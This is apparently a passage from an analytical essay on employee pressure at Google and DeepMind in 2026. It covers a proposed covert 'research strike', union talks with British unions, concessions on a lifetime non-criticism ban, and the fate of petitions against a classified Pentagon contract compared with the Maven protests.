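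DeepMind's union supporters told The Guardian they had considered a "research strike", in which staff would stop doing work likely to improve Gemini significantly but continue making minor updates so that managers didn't notice. The strike would do Google little harm if an AI model could find the same improvements.

A hidden strike has another weakness, even today. Employers make concessions to end a stoppage, so they have to know that one is happening and what would end it. Managers who see only slower progress may blame bad luck or hire more people.

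The anonymous DeepMind researcher told Nolan that automation was already making resistance harder because companies needed fewer staff. Alphabet's total headcount was still rising in March, so any such effect at Google must have come from cuts in particular teams or from employees' expectations. Automation could also strengthen a small group for a while, because if ten researchers direct work that once took 200, losing one of them does more damage to the company. Turner's advice to concentrate on a few people may therefore become more effective before it stops working altogether.

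### What the pressure achieved

The 2026 protests had some effects. Some Pentagon officials grew warier of relying on Google, and the company reportedly proposed limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons during the negotiations. The contract's weak wording on both uses may be left over from that proposal. If managers included it to reassure staff, they were at least considering employees' views.

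In May, DeepMind agreed to formal talks with the British unions, according to AInauten News' *Google DeepMind in talks with UK unions amid staff concern* (2026). Those talks failed, but by December the company had promised not to hold former employees to its lifetime ban on criticism. This is the most definite concession on this list, and it concerned employment terms, over which staff have a more direct claim than over contracts with customers.

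Google's withdrawal from the drone-swarm contest is weaker evidence of staff influence. It followed an internal ethics review, but no protest against that project is known. Staff pressure may have worked indirectly, since Google built its review process after the Maven protests.

None of this changed the known terms of the classified contract. Two cases are not enough to show that petitions no longer work at Google. Between 2018 and 2026 the job market, the company's internal forums, its defence business, its rivals and the government all changed, and the effect of any one change can't be separated from the others. The earlier defeats in 2024 add a little evidence, but they happened at the same company, where managers and employees had both learned from Maven.

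Google may have ignored the April letter because so few people signed it, in which case 9,000 signatures might have stopped the contract. But few people may have signed because they had watched Google ignore the last letter. If so, employees would first need some evidence that signing could make a difference.

The comparison is also slightly premature. Almost nine months after agreeing to work on Maven, Google announced that it would give up the project. In early December 2026 the classified contract was just over seven months old, and it is unclear when it comes up for renewal.
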